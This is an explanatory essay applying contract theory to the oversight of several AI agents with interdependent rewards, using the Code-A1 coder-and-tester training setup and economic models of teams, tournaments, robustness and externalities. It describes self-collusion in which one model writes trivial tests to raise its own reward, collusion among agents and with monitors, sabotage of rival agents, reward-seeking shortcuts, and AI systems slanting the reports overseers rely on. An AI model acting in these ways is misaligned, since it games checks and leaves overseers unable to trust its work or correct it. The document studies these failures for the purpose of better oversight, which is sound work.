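# Overseeing several AI agents whose rewards depend on one another

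## Overseers, agents and interdependent rewards

An overseer is the person, organisation or system that sets the rewards of one or more AI agents and judges their work. One overseer often trains or rewards several agents at once, and their rewards are interdependent if one agent's action can change what another receives. The relevant fields are machine learning, whose researchers build such systems, and contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how payments influence people whose actions the payer cannot see.

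Programming offers a clean case. A language model can learn to write better programs by trial and error if something grades its attempts, and the usual grader is a set of unit tests, short checks that run a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Good tests cost a lot of human labour. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, therefore trained two models side by side. The coder writes solutions. The tester reads each solution and writes five tests aimed at its weak points. The coder's reward is the share of tests that its program passes, $P$. Half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that are valid, $V$, and the other half rises as the coder fails. Leaving aside a correction for the coder's past failures, the two rewards are

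$$R_{\text{coder}} = P, \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P).$$

Since $P$ appears in both, nobody can work out either reward from one model's output alone.

The table applies the formulas to a simple case with invented pass rates. Suppose every test is valid, the coder writes either careful or careless code, and the tester writes either probing or trivial tests. Careful code passes 90% of probing tests and careless code passes 40%, while both pass every trivial test. Each cell gives the coder's reward first, then the tester's.

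| | Probing tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful code** | 0.90, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| **Careless code** | 0.40, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.50 |

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in the table is careful code with probing tests, because probing tests give the tester a higher reward whatever the coder does, and careful code gives the coder a higher reward when the tests are probing. This is also the outcome the overseer wants. The table also shows an externality, which is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's reward. If the coder switches from careful to careless code, the tester's reward rises from 0.55 to 0.80 even though the tester does nothing different.

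Suppose the overseer instead rewards both models with the pass rate, perhaps hoping to make them a team. Against careful code, the tester now gets 0.90 for probing tests and 1.00 for trivial ones. Careful code with probing tests is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but careless code with trivial tests is. The new reward rule alone causes this, since the models and pass rates are the same as before.

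Something similar happens if a single model plays both roles and collects both rewards. With valid tests the sum is $1 + P/2$, which is highest when the tests are trivial. Wang and colleagues call this failure self-collusion and give it as their reason for using two models. The usual remedy is to hide the code from the model while it writes tests, but the tests are then generic and miss the bugs in a particular program. Their two-model system did better on coding benchmarks than a single model trained under that restriction, at all three model sizes they tried. But the single model had never seen its own code while writing tests, so the comparison measures the effect of hiding the code, not the effect of self-collusion.

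### Where the dependence comes from

Interdependence can enter through the reward rule, through the environment the agents share, or through the judging.

An overseer makes agents' rewards interdependent whenever it rewards them for a joint result or by ranking. Even two agents that work on separate problems and never meet become dependent if the overseer rewards each according to their combined total, or gives a bonus to whichever did better.

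Agents that share an environment can affect one another's rewards even when the overseer scores each agent only on its own work. If one coding agent rewrites a library that another agent's program relies on, the second agent's tests may start to fail. Economists often study this kind of dependence together with joint pay. In the model of *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022), each agent either exerts effort, at a private cost $c_i$, or does not, and the project succeeds with a probability $f(S)$ that depends on the set $S$ of agents who worked. The principal can base pay only on the project's outcome, so each agent's effort affects how likely the others are to be paid.

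Judging creates dependence when one agent's report determines another's score, as the tester's tests do for the coder. The judging agent's power varies with what the overseer can check. In Code-A1, the training program runs every test against a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected answer, so the tester can choose where to look for faults but cannot fail a correct program with a wrong expected answer. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the dependence run in only one direction. A single model plays both roles. Its programs earn reward only from trusted tests that came with the problem, while its tests earn reward according to how well they separate its correct programs from its faulty ones. They warn against the simpler rule of rewarding a test because correct programs pass it, since that encourages tests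 that nearly any program would pass.

Distinguishing the sources matters because an overseer has more control over some than others. Rewriting a reward rule is easy. The overseer can sometimes give each agent its own copy of the environment, though in some cases this defeats the purpose of having a team. Reducing a judging agent's influence over the score requires an independent way to check what is true, which doesn't exist for many tasks.

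### The vocabulary of contracts

In contract theory, a principal offers payment to get something done, and an agent is the party whose actions the principal wants to influence. A contract is a rule, announced in advance, that links payment to something observable. The principal sees the results but not the actions behind them, while the agent bears the burden of those actions, a problem economists call moral hazard.

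Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, work through an example with three levels of effort:

- Idling costs the agent nothing and produces nothing.
- Moderate effort costs 1 and produces, with equal chance, a result worth 1 or a result worth 7 to the principal.
- High effort costs 2 and produces the better result five times in six.

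Suppose the contract pays 1 for the poor result and 3 for the good one. Moderate effort then brings the agent 2 on average, or 1 after costs. High effort brings about 2.67, or 0.67 after costs. The agent chooses moderate effort, and the principal keeps 2 on average.

Now suppose the contract pays nothing for the poor result and still 3 for the good one. Both levels of effort leave the agent with 0.5. The usual convention is that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it works hard and the principal keeps 3.5. Cutting the pay for the poor result has made the agent work harder, even though the principal never observes its effort.

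A contract must also satisfy the participation constraint: it has to leave the agent at least as well off as refusing it. In the example this holds automatically, because payments are never negative and idling is free. Elsewhere it does real work, since it sets a floor under what the principal must pay. (A model in training has no comparable chance to decline.)

With several agents, each agent's best response to its contract depends on what the others do, so the principal has to work out which equilibria the whole set of contracts creates. If there is more than one, the contracts alone do not determine which one the agents will reach.

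Dütting and colleagues count AI agents among the applications of the theory. Providers now mostly charge for language models by the token (the small unit of text a model processes) or by subscription, but a client could instead pay for an AI marketing agent based on the profit or audience engagement it brings in. That payment goes to the provider and doesn't change the model unless someone trains the model on it.

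### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the procedure that does this. In Code-A1 the coder writes eight solutions to the same question, and the training program scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's spread,

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \mu}{\sigma},$$

and then adjusts the model's internal weights so that solutions with a positive $\hat{A}_g$ become more probable and solutions with a negative one less so. If four solutions pass every test and four pass none, the average is 0.5, the spread is 0.5, and the values are $+1$ and $-1$. After many rounds the coder produces more of the kind of solution that used to score well. Nobody has offered the model anything, and the procedure works whether or not the model knows about the reward or wants it. A trained agent, in this sense, is an AI system whose behaviour such updates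 have shaped.

Under this formula, the tester's behaviour also determines whether the coder learns anything in a round, as well as how much it earns. The effect on learning has no obvious counterpart in the table above. If the tester writes trivial tests and all eight solutions pass, every solution scores exactly the average and the update has nothing to reinforce. The same happens if the tests are so hard that all eight fail. To steady the process, Wang and colleagues keep a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that the coder failed earlier, and average the pass rate on those with the pass rate on the new ones.

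### Many agents, or many principals

The coder and the tester are two agents with one principal. It is easy to confuse this arrangement with common agency, where several principals share one agent, because both involve more than two parties with interdependent interests. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gave the latter model its general form, in which the principals each announce a payment scheme to the agent without coordinating, and the agent responds only to the total. The strategic tension is among the principals who set the rewards, rather than among those who receive them as in a many-agent problem, because each principal can use its own offer to undo the incentives that the others have created.

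In common agency, several principals separately set incentives for the same agent. They may choose this arrangement, as when several manufacturers sell through the same broker, or it may come with the situation, as when a firm pays taxes to both a state and a federal government, or a brand manager answers to both the marketing and the finance chief. Shareholders often disagree about what their company should do, but Bernheim and Whinston treat them as a single principal because they set the managers' pay through one collective procedure. The theorems on common agency, which need their own section, deal with what principals lose by setting incentives separately.

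Both models apply to AI oversight. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, in most present-day cases one actor runs a team of agents. These cases fit the one-principal model. Common agency applies in two ways.

In the simpler case, several parties set one system's incentives. A developer trains a model, a company deploying it trains it further for its own product, and users' ratings feed into later training. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that work on alignment has mostly considered one AI agent serving one person, whereas economics and agency law have long dealt with agents who serve several principals. A trustee, for instance, may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

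The other way to apply the model reverses the roles. When several AI systems try to sway one overseer, the overseer takes the agent's place, as the one whose decision others want to influence, and the AI systems take the principals'. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) described a human version in a second paper that same year, treating a policymaker courted by outside interests, perhaps with the prospect of a lucrative industry job, as someone who auctions off a policy decision. AI systems can't offer such jobs, but a system that writes the reports an overseer relies on can make some decisions look much more attractive than others.

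### What can go wrong, and who is studying it

The broadest map of the failures comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They sort cases by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree, which yields three kinds of failure:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to achieve it.
- **Conflict:** agents with partly different objectives end up somewhere that leaves a gain on the table, in the sense that at least one of them could do better without any other doing worse.
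- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as in a market or in adversarial training.

Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate for ordinary reasons, such as having learned different conventions. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This rate predicts little about current systems, because the experiment built in the clash and used old models (versions of GPT-3.5). Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but think greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

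The coder and the tester don't quite fit this classification. When the overseer rewards both of them for the pass rate and gets trivial tests, collusion is the closest label, but both models are doing what the overseer's reward encourages.

Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make the three failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures in training and deployment, feedback between adapting systems, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or capabilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses specific to groups. They also point to credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result, a problem that an overseer who rewards agents for joint results faces constantly.

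Funders have since turned parts of this map into research programmes. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a list of open problems as part of a fund of more than £15 million (UK AISI, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, 2025). The problems include how to stop AI agents from colluding with the system that monitors them, and what "independent" should mean when a safety scheme relies on independent models checking one another. The 2026 call is backed by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. Its oversight strand, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, responds to the concern that methods built to watch one agent may not scale to large populations of them. It seeks ways to detect collusion, trace a group's failure to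 particular agents, and design incentives that keep a group safe. Applications closed in August 2026 and decisions are due in the autumn, so the call has no results yet.

For an overseer with several agents to reward, the existing evidence has to answer three questions:

1. When does interdependence distort the incentives that the overseer meant to set? In the table above one reward rule led to the wanted behaviour and another led away from it, so dependence alone is not the trouble.
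2. What does contract theory predict about such cases, and what does it recommend?
3. Does training break the prediction? *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) holds that delegation among AI agents has the same structure as the economists' problem, because it too combines hidden information with diverging goals. That is an argument from resemblance. The UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points to a difference: most economic models take an agent's preferences as given, while reinforcement learning can rewrite an AI system's preferences in response to what the system has just done.

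## Theory: paying agents by joint output or by comparison

For more than forty years, economists have studied pay for joint results and pay by comparison, mostly for human workers. Simple models show how each affects effort.

### Sharing a joint result

Two agents choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$. The team's output is $e_1 + e_2$, and an effort of $e$ costs the agent $e^2/2$. The surplus is output minus both agents' costs. Extra effort adds output at a constant rate of 1, but it adds cost at a rate of $e$, which rises as the agent works harder. The two rates are equal at $e = 1$, so the surplus is highest when both agents choose 1. Output is then 2, costs total 1, and the surplus is 1.

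If the agents split the output equally, each bears the full cost of any extra effort but keeps only half of the extra output, so it chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75. Economists call this the free-rider problem. An uneven split lowers the surplus further, because an agent with a share $s$ exerts an effort of $s$, and the surplus $1 - (s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2$ is highest when the shares are equal. Larger teams lose more. If $n$ agents share equally, each exerts an effort of $1/n$ and the surplus is $1 - 1/(2n)$, while the best possible surplus is $n/2$. Ten agents would achieve a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

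The economist Bengt Holmström gave the problem its standard form in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). An agent exerts full effort only if its pay rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. Two agents would therefore need two extra units of pay between them, but the team has only one to hand out. If the agents divide exactly what they produce (a condition called budget balance), at least one of them lacks the incentive to exert full effort.

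The remedy is to bring in an outsider who takes the output, pays each agent its full value, and charges each agent a fixed fee of 1. Both agents now choose an effort of 1. Each receives $2 - 1 = 1$, or 0.5 after the cost of effort, and the payments add up to exactly the output of 2. At any other level of output, the payments don't match the output. If output drops to 1, the agents get nothing and the outsider keeps 1. If output rises to 3, the outsider owes 4 and loses 1. This outsider, called the "budget breaker", makes efficient effort possible but has an awkward incentive, since it earns more when the team does badly.

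In Holmström's own version, the agents share the output if it reaches 2, and otherwise the outsider takes everything. Without the outsider, the agents could not credibly threaten to give up the output, because after a shortfall they would all prefer to divide it. The scheme also has an equilibrium in which neither agent works, since one agent alone would have to spend 2 in effort to earn a share of 1.

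Economists have since looked for ways to do without the outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmström's scheme can fail when agents dislike risk, but that risk aversion can also make a "massacre" contract work. This contract punishes every agent but one after a poor result and keeps the total reward within the team. Rasmusen found that it can achieve full efficiency in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, budget balance and efficiency are generally compatible if the overseer can measure output along enough dimensions. If each agent has one kind of effort, a team of $n$ agents needs more than $n/(n-1)$ dimensions, so two agents need three separate measures and a larger team needs two.

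An overseer that trains its agents is mostly free of the budget constraint, because a reward in training is just a number. It can credit each of the two agents with the full output of 2, even though the rewards then total 4. The constraint still applies if the reward is scarce, such as money for the company that supplies an agent. Giving every agent credit for the full output also makes credit assignment harder, since each agent's reward then depends heavily on what its teammates did.

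### Comparing an agent with its peers

Results depend on luck as well as effort, and some luck hits every agent at once. If ten coding agents face an unusually hard batch of problems, all ten scores drop. Write agent $i$'s result as

$$x_i = e_i + \theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the luck they share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the agent's own. Let the shared luck have a variance of 4 and each agent's own luck a variance of 1. The agent's raw result then has a variance of 5. If the overseer subtracts a peer's result, the shared luck cancels and the peer's own luck comes in, which leaves a variance of 2. Subtracting only four-fifths of the peer's result does slightly better, at 1.8. Subtracting the average of ten peers brings it down to 1.1.

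Noise matters to the overseer because an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. Take an agent whose pay is a fixed sum plus $b$ times its measured result. With the same effort costs as before, it exerts an effort of $b$, and the best choice for the principal is

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measure. If $r = 1$, the raw result justifies a $b$ of about 0.17 and the adjusted result, with one peer, about 0.36. Filtering out the shared luck has more than doubled the agent's effort.

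Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, derives this from the informativeness principle, under which a further measurement is worth putting in a contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, if locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer should cover the loss, however large. A peer's result adds information about an agent's actions when some of the same luck affects both agents. Otherwise it adds none, and subtracting it only adds noise. Holmström's 1981 working paper concludes that "Competition per se is worthless."

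The training update in Code-A1 similarly subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, so no attempt is penalized because the question was hard. The attempts all come from one model and nobody needs compensation for risk, so the benefit is a less noisy learning signal.

Filtering luck out of agents' pay can go too far. Holmström argues against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because the executives should consider prices when they invest. He also warns that comparing agents who work together can damage their cooperation or lead them to collude.

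### Prizes for rank, and sabotage

In a rank-order tournament, the simplest form of comparison, the agent with the better result wins a larger prize. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed it in 1981. The overseer only needs to tell whose output is higher, without measuring either exactly. Luck that both agents share doesn't affect who wins which prize because it can't change their order.

The gap between the two prizes sets the effort. Suppose each agent's own luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$. When the agents are evenly matched, a small extra effort $\delta$ raises the chance of winning by $\delta/2$. A prize gap of $\Delta$ therefore makes extra effort worth $\Delta/2$ per unit, and with the costs used above each agent chooses

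$$e = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

A gap of 2 between the prizes produces the efficient effort of 1. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes the tournament more attractive to enter but doesn't change effort. If luck ranged twice as widely, extra effort would be half as likely to decide the contest, so the overseer would have to double the gap to get the same effort.

But an agent can also win by making its rival do worse, a possibility Lazear added in 1989. It can, for example, refuse to help, claim credit for the rival's work or steal it. Suppose each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of the rival's output, and sabotage is three times as costly as effort, so an amount $s$ costs $3s^2/2$. A unit of sabotage improves an agent's chance of winning exactly as much as a unit of effort does, so the agent does both, with $e = \Delta/2$ and $s = \Delta/6$. The table shows the totals for two agents.

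| Prize gap | Effort per agent | Sabotage per agent | Net output | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

With sabotage possible, the prize gap of 2 that was ideal without it wastes the whole surplus. The overseer does best to halve the gap, which halves both effort and sabotage, because any gap that encourages effort also encourages sabotage. If sabotage were as easy as effort, each agent would destroy as much as it produced, and the best prize gap would be zero.

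How bad this is in practice depends on whether the agents can change each other's work. Two models that answer the same question in separate sandboxes have little opportunity for sabotage, but two coding agents with write access to the same repository could break or delete each other's code.

### When the overseer does not know what its agents can do

In all these examples, the overseer knows every action available to the agents and can calculate the best prize gap. An overseer of capable AI systems rarely knows this much. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of an agent's possible actions, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

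Suppose an agent can produce 100 at a cost of 25, and the contract pays it half of whatever it produces. Working earns the agent $50 - 25 = 25$. If it can also take an action the principal doesn't know about, it will switch only if that action earns it at least 25 too. At a half share, that requires an average output of at least 50, so the principal keeps at least 25 on average.

With a bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more, an agent who works as expected still earns 25, and the principal keeps 50. But if a free shortcut produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, the agent prefers the shortcut, and the principal is left with about 5 on average. A proportional contract protects the principal better because the agent can't raise its own pay without raising the principal's income too. Carroll proved that, very generally, no contract has a better worst case than the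 best linear one, provided that both parties are neutral towards risk and the agent never has to pay the principal. However, *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) points out that a principal who draws at random from several linear contracts can do strictly better than with any single one, if she believes that randomising protects her against what she doesn't know.

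*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends the approach to several agents and shows that tournaments perform very badly. Suppose two agents compete for a bonus $b$, which they split if they tie. Each turns out to have an extra action that takes no effort and guarantees victory over a rival who is working normally, but if both use it, neither produces anything. Both working normally can't be an equilibrium, because at least one agent expects no more than $b/2$ and could get $b$ by switching. The other is then certain to lose unless it switches too. In the only equilibrium, both use the extra action and the principal pays the bonus for no output, so paying nothing would have been safer.

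Contracts with much milder conflict have the same weakness. Dai and Toikka say that a contract aligns the agents' interests if their payments always move along one line,

$$w_i = \underline{w}_i + d_i\, t,$$

where $t$ is a single measure of how well the team did, $\underline{w}_i$ is a fixed sum and no $d_i$ is negative. Under such a contract, no two agents ever disagree about which of two results is better. For any contract that breaks this rule, they construct a game in which the agents' attempts to gain at one another's expense drag output down towards the worst possible result, or else show that the contract is worse than paying nothing for some other reason. Its guaranteed profit is therefore never above that of offering no pay. This holds even if the principal has detailed measurements of each agent's work. If the principal also wants to prevent the agents from gaining at her expense,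 pay has to be proportional to the value of the output, as in Carroll's result.

Team pay brings back the free-rider problem, and uncertainty makes it more expensive. Return to the two agents who split their output equally, each exerting 1/2 at a cost of 1/8. Suppose one of them discovers a free action. It is willing to save itself the 1/8 as long as its pay falls by no more than that, and since it receives half of the output, output can fall by as much as 1/4. The same can happen with the other agent. Output then drops from 1 to 0.5, and this is the worst that can happen. So the best possible surplus is 1, equal sharing yields 0.75 if the overseer knows the game, and equal sharing guarantees 0.5 if it doesn't. In general the guarantee under the best shares is the largest value, over the known actions, of

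$$\text{output} - \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s cost, provided that this value is positive. Ten agents who each cost 1 must produce more than 100, rather than more than 10, before the team has any guaranteed value. Agents with costlier work should receive larger shares, in proportion to the square roots of their costs.

Dai and Toikka assume that the principal can foresee every possible result and value it correctly, so their result does not show that an overseer who can't do this should reward AI agents as a team. Such an overseer may align its agents' interests with the wrong goal. For example, rewarding the coder and the tester of Code-A1 alike for the pass rate aligns their interests perfectly, but it leads them to write careless code and trivial tests, because the pass rate is not what the overseer values.

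Their worst cases also rely on agents being able to interfere with one another, which an overseer can sometimes rule out. In *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) assumes that agents can't interfere and still finds that robust contracts must link their pay. In symmetric cases where each agent either succeeds or fails, each agent's pay should rise with the other's performance. This contradicts the informativeness principle, under which an agent's pay shouldn't depend on an unrelated agent's result. The theories disagree because Holmström assumes the principal can calculate the odds of every result, while Kambhampati assumes the principal can't.

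Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches a similar recommendation by assuming instead that everyone knows the average output each combination of efforts produces, but not how output varies around that average. Suppose a team earns a bonus for reaching an output of 10, and its average output is 5. It might produce exactly 5 every time and never earn the bonus, or produce 0 and 10 equally often and earn it half the time. A fixed sum plus a share of output pays the same on average in both cases.

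Zuo proves that if even one agent in a team has a contract other than a fixed sum plus a share of output, the only "ex-post robust" equilibrium is for nobody to work. An equilibrium is ex-post robust if it remains one however output varies around its average. The result depends heavily on this condition, and agents who know more about the odds of different outputs might well work under a bonus. The theorem also requires every agent to be essential, meaning that output is zero if any one of them idles. The additive team at the start of this section wouldn't qualify, but a pipeline in which each agent needs the previous agent's work might.

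### When an available action can do grave harm

Carroll's theorem assumes that the agent can take no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. The UK AISI has pointed out that this assumption is hard to accept for AI agents.

As in the earlier example, the agent can produce 100 at a cost of 25 and receives half, but now some actions can lose 900, in which case the agent receives nothing. Suppose one of these actions is a free gamble that yields 100 slightly more than half the time and loses 900 otherwise. The agent expects just over 25 from the gamble, so it prefers gambling to working. The principal keeps 50 when the gamble succeeds and loses 900 when it fails, so she averages about $-425$. The same contract guaranteed her $+25$ when the worst result was zero.

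She could restore the theorem by counting output from the disaster upwards, so that the agent receives a share of output plus 900. The agent then has something to lose, but the principal is paying it mainly for not causing a disaster. With a possible loss of $L$, the best guarantee from a contract of this kind that gets the agent to work is

$$\left(\sqrt{100 + L} - 5\right)^2 - L,$$

which is 25 when $L = 0$ and negative once $L$ exceeds about 56. Beyond that point she does better to offer no pay, if she can count on an unpaid agent to do nothing. A possible loss only a little over half the value of the good result is enough to make the contract not worth offering.

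Dai and Toikka's team contracts have the same limitation, since they too measure from the worst outcome and rule out negative pay. In training, the overseer can make a reward as negative as it likes, but a penalty still works only on harm that occurs during training and that the overseer notices. How a principal should trade off the chance of harm against the agent's usefulness is on the UK AISI's list of open problems. If pay can't prevent the harm, the overseer has to limit what the agents can do, for example by withholding permissions.

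### Changing the size of the team instead of the reward

The overseer can also choose how many agents to use. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies contract theory to that choice. In his model $n$ identical agents each receive a fixed sum plus $b$ times a noisy measure of the team's total effort. The noise has a variance of $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $G$ grows faster than the number of agents, so large teams are disproportionately hard to assess. For a given team size the best incentive is

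$$b = \frac{q}{1 + r c\, G(n)\, \sigma^2},$$

where $q$ is the value of a unit of output, $r$ the agents' aversion to risk, and $c$ sets how costly effort is. This is the formula from the section on comparison, with noise that now depends on team size.

Let $G(n) = n^2$ and $rc\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The most profitable team has 10 agents, and $b$ is half of $q$. If the measure becomes four times as noisy and the team stays at 10, the overseer would have to cut $b$ to a fifth of $q$. If the overseer can change the team size, it does best to reduce the team to 5 agents, which fully offsets the extra noise and leaves the optimal incentive $b$ at exactly half of $q$.

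Ray presents this invariance as a general result in his abstract, but his propositions are narrower. Incentives stay constant if and only if $G$ is a power function, meaning a constant times $n$ raised to a fixed power. For other shapes, they still weaken as noise rises, but less than they would with a fixed team. With exponential growth, $G(n) = e^n - 1$, the same fourfold rise in noise lowers the best $b$ from 0.73 to 0.65 of $q$, whereas with a fixed team it would fall to about 0.41. Ray also says the invariance is lost when the agents have different costs.

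He extends the model with a supervisor, possibly another AI system, that spends resources to make the measure more accurate. The workers' incentives remain constant under the same condition, but the overseer should reward the supervisor less strongly when measurement gets noisier, because the team shrinks and there is less to supervise.

Two other assumptions matter even more for AI agents, and the first is that agents are risk-averse, which the model measures by $r$. If $r$ were zero, noise would not reduce the overseer's profit, the best $b$ would equal $q$ at any noise level, and profit would grow with every added agent, so the model would have no optimal team size. Ray suggests that $r$ can stand for a preference for safety, or for the danger that a low payoff exhausts an agent's computing budget and shuts it down. Either reading may describe some deployed systems, but he offers no measurements,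 and his simulations only plot the model's formulas.

The other is that the agents can pay to take part. In the ten-agent example, with $q$ and $c$ both equal to 1, the team produces 5 and each agent receives half of that, so variable pay totals 25. The overseer can afford this only because each agent also pays a fixed fee of 2.25. Ray's overseer is therefore Holmström's budget breaker, and the free-rider problem disappears from the model because the agents pay to join the team.

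## Theory: side effects between agents and multiple equilibria

An overseer can avoid the free-rider problem by giving each agent a separate contract that bases its pay only on its own actions. But one agent's contract may still affect the others. For example, if an overseer pays one agent to leave a shared platform, the platform may become less useful to the agents who stay. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, brought company takeovers, exclusive dealing, insurance and other cases into one model. A principal makes an offer to each of several agents, and each agent's payoff can depend on all the deals the principal makes. In this model, the best deals for the principal are often not the best for the group, and the reason depends on whether the agents can see one another's offers.

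### When agents see every offer

Suppose two agents use an old platform and an overseer wants them to join a new one. Joining costs an agent 4 and brings the overseer 2. If only one agent joins, the old platform decays and the other agent loses 3. The table gives an agent's payoff before any payment.

| | Other agent joins | Other agent stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | −4 | −4 |
| **Stay out** | −3 | 0 |

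The overseer offers each agent 1 for joining. An agent that expects the other to join gets −3 whether or not it joins, and by the usual convention it breaks the tie in the overseer's favour. "Both join" is therefore an equilibrium. The overseer gains 4 and pays the agents 2, so it keeps 2. But the agents' costs total 8, so the total surplus is 4 − 8 = −4.

Each agent accepts 1 for something that costs it 4 because the other agent's acceptance has already made refusal expensive. Segal shows that this is general. The overseer pays each agent just enough to match what it would get by refusing while everyone else accepts, so

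$$\text{profit} = \text{total surplus} - \text{sum of the agents' refusal payoffs}.$$

In the example this is $-4 - (-6) = 2$. If the other agents' deals don't affect an agent who refuses, its payoff from refusing is fixed, and the most profitable deals are also the best for the group. Otherwise the overseer can gain by choosing deals that make refusal worse. If the deals harm agents who refuse, the overseer makes too many deals.

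The overseer makes too few deals if they benefit agents who refuse. Suppose cleaning up a shared database costs an agent 4, gains the overseer 3 and gains the other agent 3. If both agents clean, the total surplus is 4. But each agent benefits from the other's cleaning whether or not it does any itself, so it won't clean unless it is paid at least 4. The overseer gains only 3 from each agent's work, so it doesn't hire anyone. Segal finds the same problem in takeovers by a buyer who would run the company better, since shareholders who keep their shares benefit from everyone else's sales.

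These directions hold if the surplus depends only on the total amount of trade and all agents trade in the same units. Segal gives a counterexample with two dissimilar agents in which trading less with one makes it worthwhile to trade more with the other. Total trade ends up too high, even though the deals benefit agents who refuse.

The distortion arises from the agents' option to refuse, so it is more relevant to AI agents that other companies supply than to models the overseer trains itself.

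### When each agent sees only its own offer

The overseer can commit to compensating an agent in advance for the effects of everyone else's deals when offers are public, because the agent can see those deals, but not when offers are private.

Segal's example is a manufacturer that supplies two competing firms. In a scaled version, the market price is 12 minus the total quantity, and production costs are ignored. If the offers are public, the manufacturer sells 3 units to each firm, so the price is 6 and each firm takes in 18. The manufacturer can charge each firm that 18, for a total of 36, which is the most that any quantity yields.

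If the offers are private instead, the manufacturer and the second firm can do better by trading 4.5 units once the first firm has agreed to pay 18 for 3 units. The price falls to 4.5, and the second firm's revenue rises from 18 to 20.25. The first firm's revenue falls to 13.50, so it has overpaid. The first firm foresees this and won't agree to pay 18. The manufacturer stops being tempted to sell more only when each firm buys 4 units, which brings in 32 altogether.

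In this example, the other deal wouldn't affect an agent who refuses, so public offers are efficient. Private offers are inefficient because the second firm's purchase harms the first firm, which has accepted. In general, under the same two conditions as before, private offers lead to too much trade if the side effects on agents who trade the efficient amount are harmful, and too little if they are beneficial. If there are no such side effects, any equilibrium with private offers is efficient. For instance, a shareholder who sells every share to a takeover buyer doesn't care how many shares the others sell.

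Private offers can also be better for the group. In the two-platform example, suppose each agent sees only its own offer. If each expects the other to join, the overseer can still get both to join by paying them 1 each. But if each expects the other to have no offer, each will demand 4, the overseer will decline to pay, and neither will join. Both agents joining, the harmful outcome, was the overseer's best choice with public offers, but it is only one of two equilibria with private offers. Segal finds that private offers tend to produce a larger surplus when the side effects on agents who trade have the same sign as those on agents who don't, but are smaller. In this example, one agent's joining harms the other only if the other stays out.

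Much of this depends on what an agent concludes from a surprising offer. Segal assumes "passive beliefs", meaning that the agent still believes the others received the offers it expected them to receive. Segal and Whinston (2003), in *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, avoid such assumptions by letting the principal offer menus of deals from which she later chooses. They obtain bounds on the possible outcomes rather than an exact prediction.

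An overseer with still more power could make its deal with one agent depend on the other's answer. Segal proves that it would then choose an efficient outcome and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. In the platform example, the overseer could propose that neither agent join and that each pay it 3. If one agent refuses, the other has to join, so the refuser loses 3 anyway. Total surplus rises from −4 to 0, and the overseer collects 6 even though neither agent joins.

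Such schemes rely on each agent's answer affecting the outcome, which is doubtful in large groups. Segal supposes that each agent's reply has a small chance of going missing. If the group grows faster than that chance shrinks, a single agent's answer eventually stops mattering, and the inefficiency returns.

### Ruling out the unwanted equilibrium

With public offers of 1 each, "both join" and "neither joins" are both equilibria on the platforms. If the other agent stays out, an agent gets −3 by joining and 0 by staying out. Both agents prefer the equilibrium in which neither joins.

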